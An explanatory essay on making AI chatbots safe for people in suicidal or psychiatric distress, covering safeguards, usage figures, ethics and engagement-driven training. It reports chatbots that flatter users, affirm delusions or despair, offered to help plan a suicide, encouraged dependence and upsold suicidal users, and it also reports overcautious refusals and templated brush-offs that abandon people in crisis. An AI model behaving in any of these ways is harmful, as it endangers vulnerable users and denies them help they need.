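# Harm avoidance as a design priority for AI products serving people in distress

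## People in distress and the AI products they use

Harm avoidance, as a design priority for an AI product, is the principle that its makers should put the safety of users in distress ahead of other goals, such as growth, long sessions or high ratings. Distress here means suffering that impairs a person's judgment or safety, whether or not their life is at immediate risk. It includes suicidal thoughts, delusions, mania, self-injury and eating disorders. The principle now matters in practice because millions of people talk to chatbots about these problems, and companies designed most of those chatbots for other purposes.

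OpenAI endorses the principle. In *Helping people when they need it most*, it said its top priority was making sure that ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse". Its conduct has been less clear. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, safety researchers had the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but they were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study behind the idea was too small. OpenAI adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. An opinion piece in Psychiatric Times (2025) argued that a safe chatbot would earn less because it would need less engagement and less flattery. In June 2026, several US states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety as it prepared to go public, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into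 possible user harm* (2026).

Companies can fail people in distress by avoiding conversation with them as well as by seeking too much of it. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that fear of lawsuits leads some companies to build chatbots that back away from anyone who seems to be in crisis.

### The products, and where their safeguards sit

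General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are designed to help with any task. Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, act as a friend, partner or character over many conversations. Purpose-built mental health apps, such as Woebot and Wysa, offer exercises or conversation based on psychological treatment.

Mental health apps have the best clinical evidence, but it is less relevant to crises than one might expect. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) cites randomised trials of Woebot and of Therabot, a generative chatbot that experts adapted for treatment. Such trials report fewer symptoms in people with mild to moderate problems, but they tend to exclude people at acute or high risk. Most people use something else. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US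 adults, found that 44% said they used ChatGPT and about one in ten or fewer said they used Character.AI. Someone who already asks ChatGPT about recipes and spreadsheets can start confiding in it without having chosen a mental health service.

Safeguards can sit in several places in such a product. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, distinguish three layers:

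- **Model:** what the developer trains the underlying language model to do. The tools here include fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers).
- **Product:** what the user sees and touches, including the interface and the way it presents help.
- **Policy:** the company's rules, and the human and automated reviews that apply them.

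When a person types that they want to die, the model's training shapes the wording of the reply. Anthropic's Claude also has a product measure, a separate classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that can add a banner with crisis resources. Policy determines whether any employee reads the exchange.

The layers often belong to different companies. A developer trains the model, and a deployer may build its own product on top. Meta, for instance, supplies a safety model that flags suicide and self-harm content, but leaves it to the developers who build on its Llama models to switch on blocking or banners, so two apps built on the same model can treat the same message differently. Product decisions can also determine which model answers. In September 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI was beginning to route conversations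 with signs of acute distress to its slower "reasoning" models, because it found that they applied safety guidelines more consistently. Saltz and Leibowicz also place the commercial tension in the product layer, where a team may have company-wide goals, such as keeping a conversation going or being liked, that conflict with what is safest for the user.

### From passive thoughts to an attempt

Clinicians grade suicide risk by severity, most notably with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives different providers a common language for it. In Saltz and Leibowicz's summary, the range starts with passive ideation, in which a person wishes to be dead but does not mean to bring it about. It then rises through active ideation (thinking of killing oneself), a plan, the intent to act, preparatory behaviour (steps taken towards an attempt) and the attempt itself. A person who writes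 that they would rather not wake up tomorrow and a person who has chosen a day for an attempt are both expressing suicidal thoughts, but they need different responses.

Non-suicidal self-injury is self-injury without any wish to die. People do it to relieve or communicate acute emotional pain. Its treatment differs from that for suicidal thoughts. Dialectical behaviour therapy, one of the best-supported treatments for both problems, teaches people who self-injure other ways of coping, while suicidal thoughts may call for a safety plan, which is a written list of warning signs, coping steps and contacts, with measures to put lethal means out of reach. However, the two often occur in the same person over time, and past self-injury is among the most reliable indicators of later suicide risk. A chatbot therefore misreads the person if it treats every mention of self-injury as a suicide emergency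 or dismisses it as harmless coping.

People also move along this range in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation, so an assessment made at the start of an evening may be wrong by the end of it.

Clinicians also cannot say with any certainty who will go on to die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. By that rule of thumb, a clinician who correctly identified a hundred high-risk people and predicted that each would die would be wrong about 96 or 97 of them. A person labelled "low-risk" may also soon act on thoughts they never voiced. Prediction is even harder for chatbots, because the strongest predictor is past behaviour and most AI systems have no access to a user's history. But most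 of the people who will not die are still in real trouble when they write, and a product can respond to their distress without predicting whether they will die.

### How many people

*Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Stade, Tait and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 13 to 17 million US adults use general-purpose language models for their mental health. In the study's sample, 24% did so. The researchers suspected that the sample included too many keen adopters of technology, so they scaled the share down using population estimates of language model use.

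In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, one in ten US adults reported using chatbots for emotional support, which comes to over 26 million people in a country of more than 260 million adults. Among adults under 30, the share was one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Estimates depend a good deal on how the question is worded. When KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked adults in almost the same weeks whether they had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, 16% said yes.

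A commonly cited figure is that 22.2% of Americans aged 18 to 21 have used generative AI for mental health advice. It comes from *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025. Only 147 of them were 18 or over, and the researchers urge caution. A simple calculation gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), based on a second survey in November 2025, has no separate percentage for that age group. It put use across ages 12 to 21 at 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people, up from 13.1% in the earlier survey. Some of the rise may come from a change in the question, which first asked about feeling sad, angry or nervous and later added stress.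 For comparison, RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.8% of people aged 12 to 21 had received counselling from a professional.

Feeling sad or nervous is a long way from crisis, and for crisis the main public figure is a company's own. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), dated 27 October 2025, the company estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. A further estimate put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07% of weekly users. In September 2026, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI gave its weekly users as 1.2 billion. If the 2025 share still holds, then

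0.0015 × 1,200,000,000 = 1,800,000

people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and some 840,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups.

That "if" matters because the two figures are eleven months apart, and both the models and their users have changed in that time. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a figure of 900 million weekly users in February, and the same share of that was 1.35 million. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, and that its detection has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful fraction of such conversations. At this scale, an error of 0.05 percentage points means 600,000 people. The estimate also leaves out anyone who shows only implicit signs. There appears to be no newer public figure, since Varadarajan and colleagues were still citing 0.15%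 in November 2026.

### Why they turn to a chatbot

People in distress may turn to chatbots because care is scarce and chatbots are free. Users in the study by Stade and colleagues reported trouble getting treatment, particularly because of cost and insurance. But Varadarajan and colleagues studied people with more serious problems and found that most were in treatment. They recruited 202 US adults online who, in the past year, had used a chatbot for emotional support and had also had suicidal thoughts, self-injury, emergency or inpatient care, or a diagnosed condition with symptoms or treatment. Just over half reported suicidal ideation. Of the participants, 71.3% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, and only 15.3% had gone the whole year without professional care.

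Asked why they had turned to AI instead of a person, 62.4% said they did not want to burden or worry anyone, and 53.0% feared judgment or misunderstanding. Fewer cited cost (30.7%) or delays in getting professional help (29.2%). Only 40.1% said they had no one they trusted to talk to. About one in five were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that a hospital stay would leave nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease.

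The survey listed more interpersonal reasons than practical ones, which may have skewed the totals. And because the sample included only people who already use chatbots, it cannot show how common such use is. But a shortage of care is hard to accept as the explanation when people with therapists and friends still confide in software. The finding is also clinically worrying because, according to one prominent theory of suicide, feeling like a burden to others contributes to the wish to die. Telling the person to talk to someone may therefore mean asking them to do what they opened the chatbot to avoid. The participants with the most risk markers were also less inclined than the others to favour crisis resources or a handoff to a human.

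In the sample, 16.3% of people used AI as their only support, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

### The harms to be avoided

Some harms come from what a chatbot writes, most obviously when it supplies dangerous information. Access to lethal means raises the risk that a person will act on suicidal thoughts, and a detailed answer can be a form of access. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can break down over long conversations, which a person in distress may well have.

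A chatbot can also affirm hopelessness or delusion. The cause is often sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. When a patient feels like a burden, a skilled clinician acknowledges the feeling and then asks to look at the evidence together, whereas a sycophantic model agrees that the person is a burden. The article on OpenAI's response, as published in Khaleej Times, describes ChatGPT offering to help users talk to spirits, build a force field vest or plan a suicide. Among the 202 adults in the survey, 54.0% said a chatbot had at least once normalised a harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced an ungrounded belief. The share was 44.1% among those without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% among those with them, and 90.5% among the 21 people who had been psychiatric inpatients that year.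 How often people used AI made no detectable difference. These figures are based on recollections and cannot show whether chatbots behaved worse towards people at higher risk or whether those people brought harder conversations. Only 3.0% of the whole sample called their interactions harmful often or very often, and people with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as the rest, so a developer who tracked only average satisfaction would miss the problem.

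Fostering dependence is slower and easier to mistake for kindness. 404 Media published messages between ChatGPT and Austin Gordon, whose death led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. When Gordon wrote about a break-up, the chatbot answered as a friend might: "Keep coming back here when you need." In the survey, invitations to keep talking, promises of confidentiality and therapist-like conduct were the three behaviours most closely associated with reliance on AI.

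Other harms come from what a product fails to do, such as missing a user's disclosure of distress. Usage data cannot settle how much moral weight an omission carries compared with an act. OpenAI has said that content usually slipped past its blocks because its classifier underestimated how severe the content was. For a time, the company's investigators searched for fraud and foreign influence operations but did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. A missed disclosure matters more when nobody else knows. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Among the young people RAND surveyed who used chatbots for mental health advice, 63% had told no one that they did so.

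The remaining harm is abandonment, in which the system recognises the danger and withdraws. Kaveladze and colleagues give the example of a teenager who opens up for the first time, receives a templated helpline message and takes it as a reason not to try again. They rely on argument rather than an experiment, and several of them work for Microsoft or for a company that trains people in suicide prevention. Saltz and Leibowicz similarly suggest that cutting off a conversation in a moment of crisis may itself be harmful. The survey lends this some indirect support. In it, 81.2% of participants had received generic or repetitive replies, and these were associated with bad outcomes, such as stronger urges to self-harm, almost as closely as sycophancy was.

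## The argument for putting harm avoidance above engagement

Hardly anyone defends letting some users come to serious harm so that others will chat for longer. People disagree about how much a company must give up to prevent that harm, and about why it would owe so much to people who never became its patients. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A bad response to a person in distress can contribute to grave harm, and some of that harm is irreversible.
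2. Distress weakens people's ability to protect their own interests.
3. The company knows more about its product than users do, and it controls the design.
4. Users tell the product things they tell nobody else, and come to rely on it.
5. Anyone with that much power over a dependent person's interests has a special duty to protect them.
6. Engagement is at best a proxy for benefit to the user, so more of it cannot by itself justify the risk.

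Therefore, where engagement conflicts with the safety of users in distress, the company should put their safety first.

### Grave harm and weakened judgment

In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, the psychiatrist Allen Frances (2025) interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself. Whiteside describes a suicidal crisis as tunnel vision, in which people see only one way to end the pain and struggle to feel hope, solve problems or remember their past resilience. They may make permanent decisions they would never otherwise make, without realising that the urge will probably ease within days or even hours.

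Lost engagement is easier to recover from than harm, since someone who closes the app tonight can open it again tomorrow. Because most suicidal crises are brief, a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot can do a great deal to help a person through one or to make it worse.

Still, most people at high risk do not die by suicide, so a designer is usually dealing with a small chance of a death. Other harms are slower and easier to reverse. A lonely user who talks to a companion chatbot for three hours a night may be worse off for it but can still cut back next month, so the gravity of suicide does not settle how a company should treat that user.

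Distress can weaken people's judgment without removing it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), mental health shapes people's capacity to hold accurate beliefs and act on their values. But the participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gave intelligible reasons for confiding in software, such as the fear that a hospital stay would leave a sick husband alone. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Situating Vulnerability* that the same person may be hard to mislead about facts yet highly exposed to emotional attachment, and that someone may become vulnerable within a few months, after a divorce or a diagnosis. To justify a particular safeguard, a company therefore has to show that distress weakens the specific kind of judgment the safeguard is meant to protect.

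### Knowledge, control and reliance

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed US adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. They interviewed 18 people, and smaller groups later kept four-week diaries, joined focus groups or gave exit interviews. Most participants had started with work, school or planning tasks and drifted towards personal matters. One noticed the change only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

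A company can look for that drift across millions of accounts and test which features speed it up, while each user sees only their own conversations. However, the company's knowledge is statistical. OpenAI could estimate that about 1,500 in every million weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but it does not have a clinician's knowledge of any of them. That supports a duty to choose safe defaults more firmly than a duty to make clinical judgments about individual users. A company may also know about a risk and fail to act on it. After OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update in April 2025, it admitted that the problem "was not treated as a launch-blocking safety concern" (quoted in Vecchione et al.).

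Like the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed, participants told the chatbot things they kept from friends and family for fear of being judged or a burden. They also expected privacy that the law does not give them.

These users relied on the product, but it is less clear that they trusted it. Many knew that it tended to take their side and that they might become dependent on it, but they kept using it because the alternatives were too expensive or too awkward. "Reliance" is therefore more accurate than "trust", and it is enough to support the argument.

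### The duty to people who depend on us

In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (1985), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that a person's vulnerability to us creates a special duty towards them, even if we never made a commitment. People usually explain such duties by commitments, such as a doctor taking on a patient or a friend making a promise. On Goodin's account, parents owe their children care because a child's welfare depends so heavily on what the parents do. Responsibility grows with how much one person can affect another's interests. *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) describes his principle as a duty to prevent harm to those who are especially vulnerable to our actions and choices.

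On this account, people are vulnerable to a particular agent in a particular respect. *The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay on a philosophy blog, breaks the relation into four parts: the person at risk, the agent who can affect them, the interest under threat, and the agent's power over that interest. For a suicidal user of a chatbot, the agent is the company that makes it, the interest is the user's life, and the power is control over what the chatbot writes and how it ends a conversation. The company that makes the same user's spreadsheet software has no comparable power. Goodin also counts harm caused by neglect, so the duty covers missing a user's disclosure as well as giving a dangerous reply.

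If everyone is vulnerable to somebody, the principle could place unlimited demands on everyone. Goodin answered that it is "first and foremost an argument for aiding those in dire need". That applies much more clearly to a person in crisis than to someone who is bored.

Rogers and colleagues also reject Goodin's view that it makes no difference how one person came to depend on another. They side with the philosopher Eva Kittay, who argued that it often matters. Their correction strengthens the case against AI companies, because a company that designs a chatbot to remember personal details and speak warmly has helped to create the user's reliance on it.

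Goodin also argues that exploiting such a position is wrong because it takes unfair advantage of people. The opportunity to do so is greatest when the stronger party controls something that the weaker one needs and cannot get elsewhere. *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* describes a similar case, in which an "AI Psychologist" on the platform CHAI suggested upgrading to a paid tier to discuss suicidal thoughts further. Replika also suggested an upgrade after the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, but did not make it a condition of discussing them.

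Medical ethics supports a similar duty on different grounds. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress built their influential framework on four principles: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. Beauchamp explains in *The 'Four Principles' Approach to Health Care Ethics* that non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm, while beneficence includes preventing harm and weighing benefits against risks. A company fails in non-maleficence if its chatbot agrees that a user's life is hopeless, and in beneficence if the chatbot overlooks the user's disclosure of despair.

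Clinicians accept a duty of care, with enforceable rules on when and how to act, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that AI has no equivalent. According to *Professional Responsibilities*, Goodin thought that the unequal relationship between professionals and clients explains much of what professionals owe. The client knows less, has a basic need at stake and has to rely on the professional. In his view, this is why professionals must respond in an emergency and why a therapist cannot drop a client without notice and time to find someone else. A person who confides in a chatbot is in much the same position, but nobody at the company has agreed to look after them.

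### Engagement as a proxy

Users may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because they find it hard to stop, and a count of their visits looks the same either way. Vecchione and colleagues observe that the qualities that make a system feel helpful can also make it harder to leave.

This does not make engagement bad. Treatment works only if people keep coming, and a good relationship with a therapist is among the best predictors that they will. For an isolated person, the time spent talking may itself be the benefit. One participant in the study, a remote worker with few outside contacts, used Claude as a "pseudo friend". Another talked to a chatbot because they had no one else, and would not have wished that on anyone.

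The argument requires only that engagement has no value apart from its effect on users. A product team that counts longer sessions as a gain must then show that they leave users better off. The argument does not depend on whether engagement-driven design actively harms people in distress.

### Three meanings of "priority"

A company that calls safety its top priority could mean any of three things. The first is a constraint, which forbids certain acts whatever the gain, as in Whiteside's demand that chatbots never advise on lethal methods. The second is a strict ranking, in which any harm to a user in distress outweighs any amount of another good. The third is a heavy weighting, in which such harm counts for far more than ordinary gains but not infinitely more.

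Suppose that a company considers a message asking users to stay when they are about to leave. It would show the message to a million users, of whom 1,500 are in crisis. That share matches OpenAI's 0.15%, but the other figures are invented:

- Of the 998,500 users who are not in crisis, one in five stays for another conversation.
- Of the 1,500 in crisis, 2% come to serious harm because they stay up talking instead of sleeping or ringing a friend.
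- Another 1% of those in crisis escape serious harm because they keep talking until the worst has passed.
- The company could hide the message whenever its system detects a crisis. The system catches 80% of people in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| Option | Extra conversations, users not in crisis | People in crisis harmed | People in crisis helped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Show the message to everyone | 199,700 | 30 | 15 |
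| Hide it when the system detects a crisis | 197,703 | 6 | 3 |
| Drop it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary product test would detect the effect in the first column immediately but would probably miss those in the other two, because 30 people in a million is 0.003%.

A constraint such as "never urge a person in crisis to stay" leads to the second option because the company can apply the rule only to people its system detects. A strict ranking leads to the third option because six people still come to harm under the second.

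With a weighting, the answer depends on the weight. Let *w* be the number of worthwhile conversations that one serious harm outweighs, and count each serious harm averted at the same rate. Then:

Show to everyone: 199,700 − 15*w*

Hide when detected: 197,703 − 3*w*

Drop: 0

Hiding the message is better than showing it to everyone once *w* passes about 166, and dropping it is best only above about 65,900. At a weight of 10,000, the company should therefore hide the message. Showing it to everyone would still be better than dropping it at that weight, so a team that considered only whether to launch would launch it without looking for the better design.

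Those sums count every extra conversation as a benefit. If only one in ten leaves the user better off, the benefit under the second option falls to about 19,770, and dropping the message becomes the best option once *w* passes about 6,590. With the same weight of 10,000, the company should now drop it. The best option can therefore depend on how much the extra engagement helps users, as well as on the weight given to harm.

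Many people doubt that any number of pleasant chats could outweigh the loss of one life, and this intuition supports ranking harm avoidance strictly above engagement. But people also accept tiny risks of death for small conveniences, as when they drive to a shop, and a strict ranking would forbid that.

A more serious problem with this argument is that safeguards also hurt people. A frightened user can feel dismissed by a helpline message, and a false alarm can embarrass someone who was writing a novel. Saltz and Leibowicz report that sending emergency services can be dangerous for minority groups at higher risk of police violence, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear involuntary detention. Xu and colleagues add that users turned away by one platform may move to less governed tools. They call a colder system "a differently unsafe one" because withdrawing recognition can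 hurt people whose distress comes partly from being disbelieved.

If any harm outweighs any gain, a company may neither run these safeguards nor leave them out. It could be sure of causing no further harm only by withdrawing the product, and the people who depended on it would then lose its help. In the example, dropping even one message takes help away from 15 people.

A defender of strict ranking could say that companies should first minimize total harm and use other goods only to break ties. That avoids the contradiction, but exact ties are very rare, so the interests of the other 998,500 users would almost never count.

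Beauchamp does not read "do no harm" as a promise never to cause harm, and he and Childress reject a fixed order of priority between avoiding harm and doing good. For example, drawing blood hurts the donor slightly but may save a life. A company following this view would prohibit a few acts that almost never help anyone in crisis and weigh harm heavily in every other decision. It has to set that weight before it sees the engagement figures so that they don't determine the choice.

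### Paternalism

Adults are entitled to talk about death, to decline help and to spend their evenings as they like. A company that protects them from themselves may treat them as incompetent. Rogers and colleagues think Goodin's principle encourages this because it is meant to protect people but not to promote their agency. Some protection also creates new vulnerability, which they call "pathogenic". Their example is the Australian federal government's intervention after a 2007 report on child sexual abuse in remote Aboriginal communities. They argue that the government equated vulnerability with limited competence and made the communities more vulnerable.

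Much of what harm avoidance requires does not override anyone's choice. Users did not ask for a plea to stay, and they lose no freedom if the company leaves it out. On Beauchamp's account, an autonomous choice also needs adequate understanding and freedom from controlling interference by others, so a design that takes advantage of a person's tunnel vision does not respect their autonomy.

The objection has more force when a company restricts whole groups. Xu and colleagues imagine a user aged 78 who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. A company with separate rules for older, ill and isolated people must apply either the strictest rule or whichever one matches first. If it applies the strictest, people with several troubles get the most restricted product. A distressed user who fits no category gets no protection. Xu and colleagues propose that the product should respond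 to the situation a conversation reveals and drop its assessment when the situation changes. They make an exception for minors because a chatbot may shape a child's expectations of relationships without any sign in the conversation, so age is the only warning a company has.

Some conflicts remain, because an adult in crisis may refuse help that would keep them alive. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025) borrows the advance directive from community mental health care, where people use it to record how they want others to treat them in a crisis. A chatbot could ask early on whom the user would want to turn to, and later suggest contacting that person as one option. The company would then be following the wishes of the users who answered.

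But people can also write instructions of the opposite kind. Whiteside describes scripts that suicidal people share online, which set up an AI "therapist" and tell it never to refer them to a professional. A company that honours every earlier instruction would have to honour those too. To favour one kind over the other, the company needs a reason, such as evidence that the user was calmer when writing it, and a chatbot will often lack that evidence.

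### Lost benefits and missing promises

For some people, a chatbot is the only help within reach. One participant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues could not pay $200 for therapy and found even a reduced rate too high. Others valued an immediate answer or help putting their feelings into words. Xu and colleagues cite documented cases in which companion chatbots eased suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to. Safeguards that drive such people away may therefore lead to deaths.

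This is a stronger objection to blunt restrictions than to the priority itself. Losing one's only listener is also a harm, so a principle that places harm avoidance above engagement must count it alongside the harm of a dangerous reply. The value of the help does not excuse its risks, though. Vecchione and colleagues argue that users accept those risks because they have no other support, and call this a structurally unfair trade-off. In Goodin's terms, a lack of alternatives makes exploitation possible and gives the stronger party more responsibility. Vecchione and colleagues studied 18 people, all of them already regular users, so their findings can explain why people accept the trade-off but not how many gain or lose by it.

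Goodin argued that people can have duties to those who depend on them without having offered care. His argument would apply even to a company that says it sells only a general assistant, perhaps with a notice that the assistant is no therapist, and that users who treat it as one do so by choice. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* quotes him as writing that responsibilities to dependent people "both precede and constrain any bargain" between the parties. *Promises and Contracts* attributes to him the view that a promise binds because the other person plans around it and would be hurt by a betrayal, and that people can come to rely on someone in the same way without a promise. Sellers also owe their customers a reasonably safe product whether or not the contract mentions it.

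Some critics doubt that vulnerability can explain so much. In Obler and Goodin's *Defending the Welfare State* (1986), the political scientist Jeffrey Obler disputed the claim that duties to needy strangers come from the same source as duties to family. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* also suggests that Goodin overstated his case, arguing that vulnerability may show that somebody should help without showing why a particular agent must.

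Even someone who completely rejects Goodin's argument has to accept non-maleficence, and people are bound not to hurt others whether or not they have promised anything. A company whose chatbot encourages despair or sells upgrades to a suicidal user therefore can't defend itself by saying it made no promise. The lack of a promise counts somewhat against more demanding duties, such as paying for crisis staff, where the company's ability to help matters. *The Vulnerability Principle* gives the example of an airline passenger who stops breathing. The duty to attempt resuscitation falls most heavily on those with training, and the essay excuses a philosopher who has none. A chatbot maker without clinical expertise is more like the philosopher than a doctor, but it can still direct users to trained help, just as the philosopher can call the crew.

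### Avoiding harm and avoiding blame

Kaveladze and colleagues accuse some companies of limiting their own liability in the name of safety. In their account, developers weigh a chatbot's benefits against both the risk of harm to users and the company's liability for that harm. The resulting product readily answers a mild question about sadness but responds to a high-risk question with a refusal or a standard helpline referral.

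They concede that avoidance protects users from unreliable guidance and hinders deliberate misuse, but it also withholds emotional support when the person needs it most. A cold referral may backfire, especially if the person cannot afford the service or has had a bad experience with it. They argue that avoidance, repeated across millions of conversations, could damage a population's mental health, which they call "unacceptable".

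Instead, they want chatbots that keep talking, ask about risk and help the person find a realistic next step, as a trained layperson would. The chatbot would still tell users that human support is more reliable, and would recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objected. They limit the proposal to adults and older adolescents. They also want independent audits, and suggest that governments might shield from liability developers who can show their product follows agreed design guidelines.

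Avoiding harm is different from avoiding liability. A company that wants to avoid harm has to find out what happened to users after it referred them to a helpline, while one that wants to avoid blame can stop once it has displayed the number. Because transcripts preserve every dangerous sentence a chatbot wrote, but nothing records that a person it turned away never called, companies that fear lawsuits will tend to worry more about saying too much than about doing too little. The two goals sometimes coincide, as when a chatbot refuses to explain a lethal method.

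The charge about motive is harder to establish. A developer might restrict its chatbot because it thinks the model is too unreliable for a crisis, and users would see the same product whichever motive it had. Kaveladze and colleagues offer no internal documents that would show which motive a developer had. They cite a survey in which most people who had used a chatbot in a crisis wanted as much help as possible and worried less about harm. The survey's ten authors all signed this paper too. If distress weakens people's ability to protect themselves, the fact that they worried less is poor evidence that the risk is small.

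Microsoft's research arm supported the work, and seven of the 14 authors were Microsoft employees for at least part of the paper's preparation. The company makes the Copilot chatbot and could benefit from the legal protection that the paper recommends. This is a reason to examine the proposed protection closely, though it does not refute the argument, which criticises the industry's own habits. A developer could satisfy a list of guidelines as mechanically as it now displays a phone number, so the protection would serve users only if the audits measured how people fared.

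Frances accuses OpenAI of making engagement almost its only priority, and expects a safe chatbot to be "much less profitable". Whiteside adds that companies gain free data from the time people spend talking. Like Kaveladze and colleagues, she wants chatbots to connect with people in the moment and guide them towards human help. She goes further than they do in wanting the chatbot to tell a suicidal user, every time, that it is a machine.

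Frances gives no figures for the lost profit, and the size of the loss probably depends on the safeguard. In the invented example, hiding the message from people in crisis eliminated 1% of the extra conversations. Making a chatbot less flattering would affect every user, so the loss could be much larger. Subscriptions also make the loss harder to estimate. Someone who pays $20 a month pays the same for ten minutes as for a hundred hours, and long conversations cost the company more to run. The company benefits from keeping the subscriber, which may or may not require keeping them talking.

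Both criticisms can apply to the same product. A company that earns more from loyal users and fears lawsuits has reason to encourage a lonely person's attachment for months, then end the conversation when that person mentions suicide. Better crisis replies would make that response less harsh, but they would not address the attachment the product had already encouraged.

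## How optimising for engagement can harm distressed users

A chatbot can learn to keep unhappy people using it without anyone at the company intending that. Training the model on what users like and choosing between versions of it by how users respond are ordinary practices, and together they are enough to cause this.

### From user ratings to a harmful reply

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. Engineers take a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the system scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it.

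*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), explains that because people tend to like being agreed with, training AI on human preferences can favour flattery and unwarranted affirmation. It cites research in which a single exchange with a sycophantic AI left people surer of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a personal conflict.

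The company first uses ratings to shape the model, then tries candidate versions on some of its users and compares usage data to help choose one. An agreeable, attentive version is likely to do well on both ratings and usage.

A chatbot that is too warm does little harm when it overpraises a cover letter, but it may also agree with someone who writes that their friends only pretend to like them. That person may rate the answer highly because it matches how they feel. If the chatbot also ends every reply with a question, it gives them a reason to stay up typing when they could be asleep or on the phone to someone.

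In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested part of this path by altering the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. This made the model more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning inclined to joke, claim feelings and show interest in the user. They then randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to versions ranging from cold to very warm for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks.

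After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4. But people's attachment, seen in their sadness at ending conversations, grew over the month, mostly in the final week when they were about to lose daily access. It grew faster with the warm versions. A company that collects ratings after single chats would overestimate how long people will enjoy the warmth and would miss the attachment. Moderately warm versions scored highest on both engagement and attachment, so optimising for likeability will tend to produce a chatbot that is also among the hardest to part with.

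### What an average hides

An A/B test randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product, then compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the product. But the test usually compares averages, and only for what the company has chosen to measure.

Suppose that each group has 100,000 users, of whom 150 are in crisis (OpenAI's 0.15% again; the other figures are invented). Users rate the chatbot out of five. The new version raises ratings by 0.10 among everyone else and lowers them by two whole points among people in crisis. The average change is

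0.9985 × 0.10 − 0.0015 × 2.00 ≈ 0.097

If the new version had not affected the people in crisis, the team would have seen a gain of 0.100. Nobody would notice the difference between that and the gain the team actually saw, so the team would launch the new version.

The real situation may be worse, because a person may give five stars to a chatbot that confirms their despair, and the harmful conversation would then raise the average rating.

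Analysing the 150 people in crisis separately helps, but only in a large test. Suppose the team counts harmful replies, and the new version raises the share of people in crisis who get one from 10% to 20%. With 100,000 users in each group, that is 15 people against 30, a gap that chance would rarely produce. With 10,000 users in each group, it is one or two people against three, from which the team can conclude almost nothing. OpenAI describes its pre-launch A/B tests as small in scale.

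### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began tracking ChatGPT's use closely in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues did not see why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure. These details come from a New York Times investigation, republished by Khaleej Times, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

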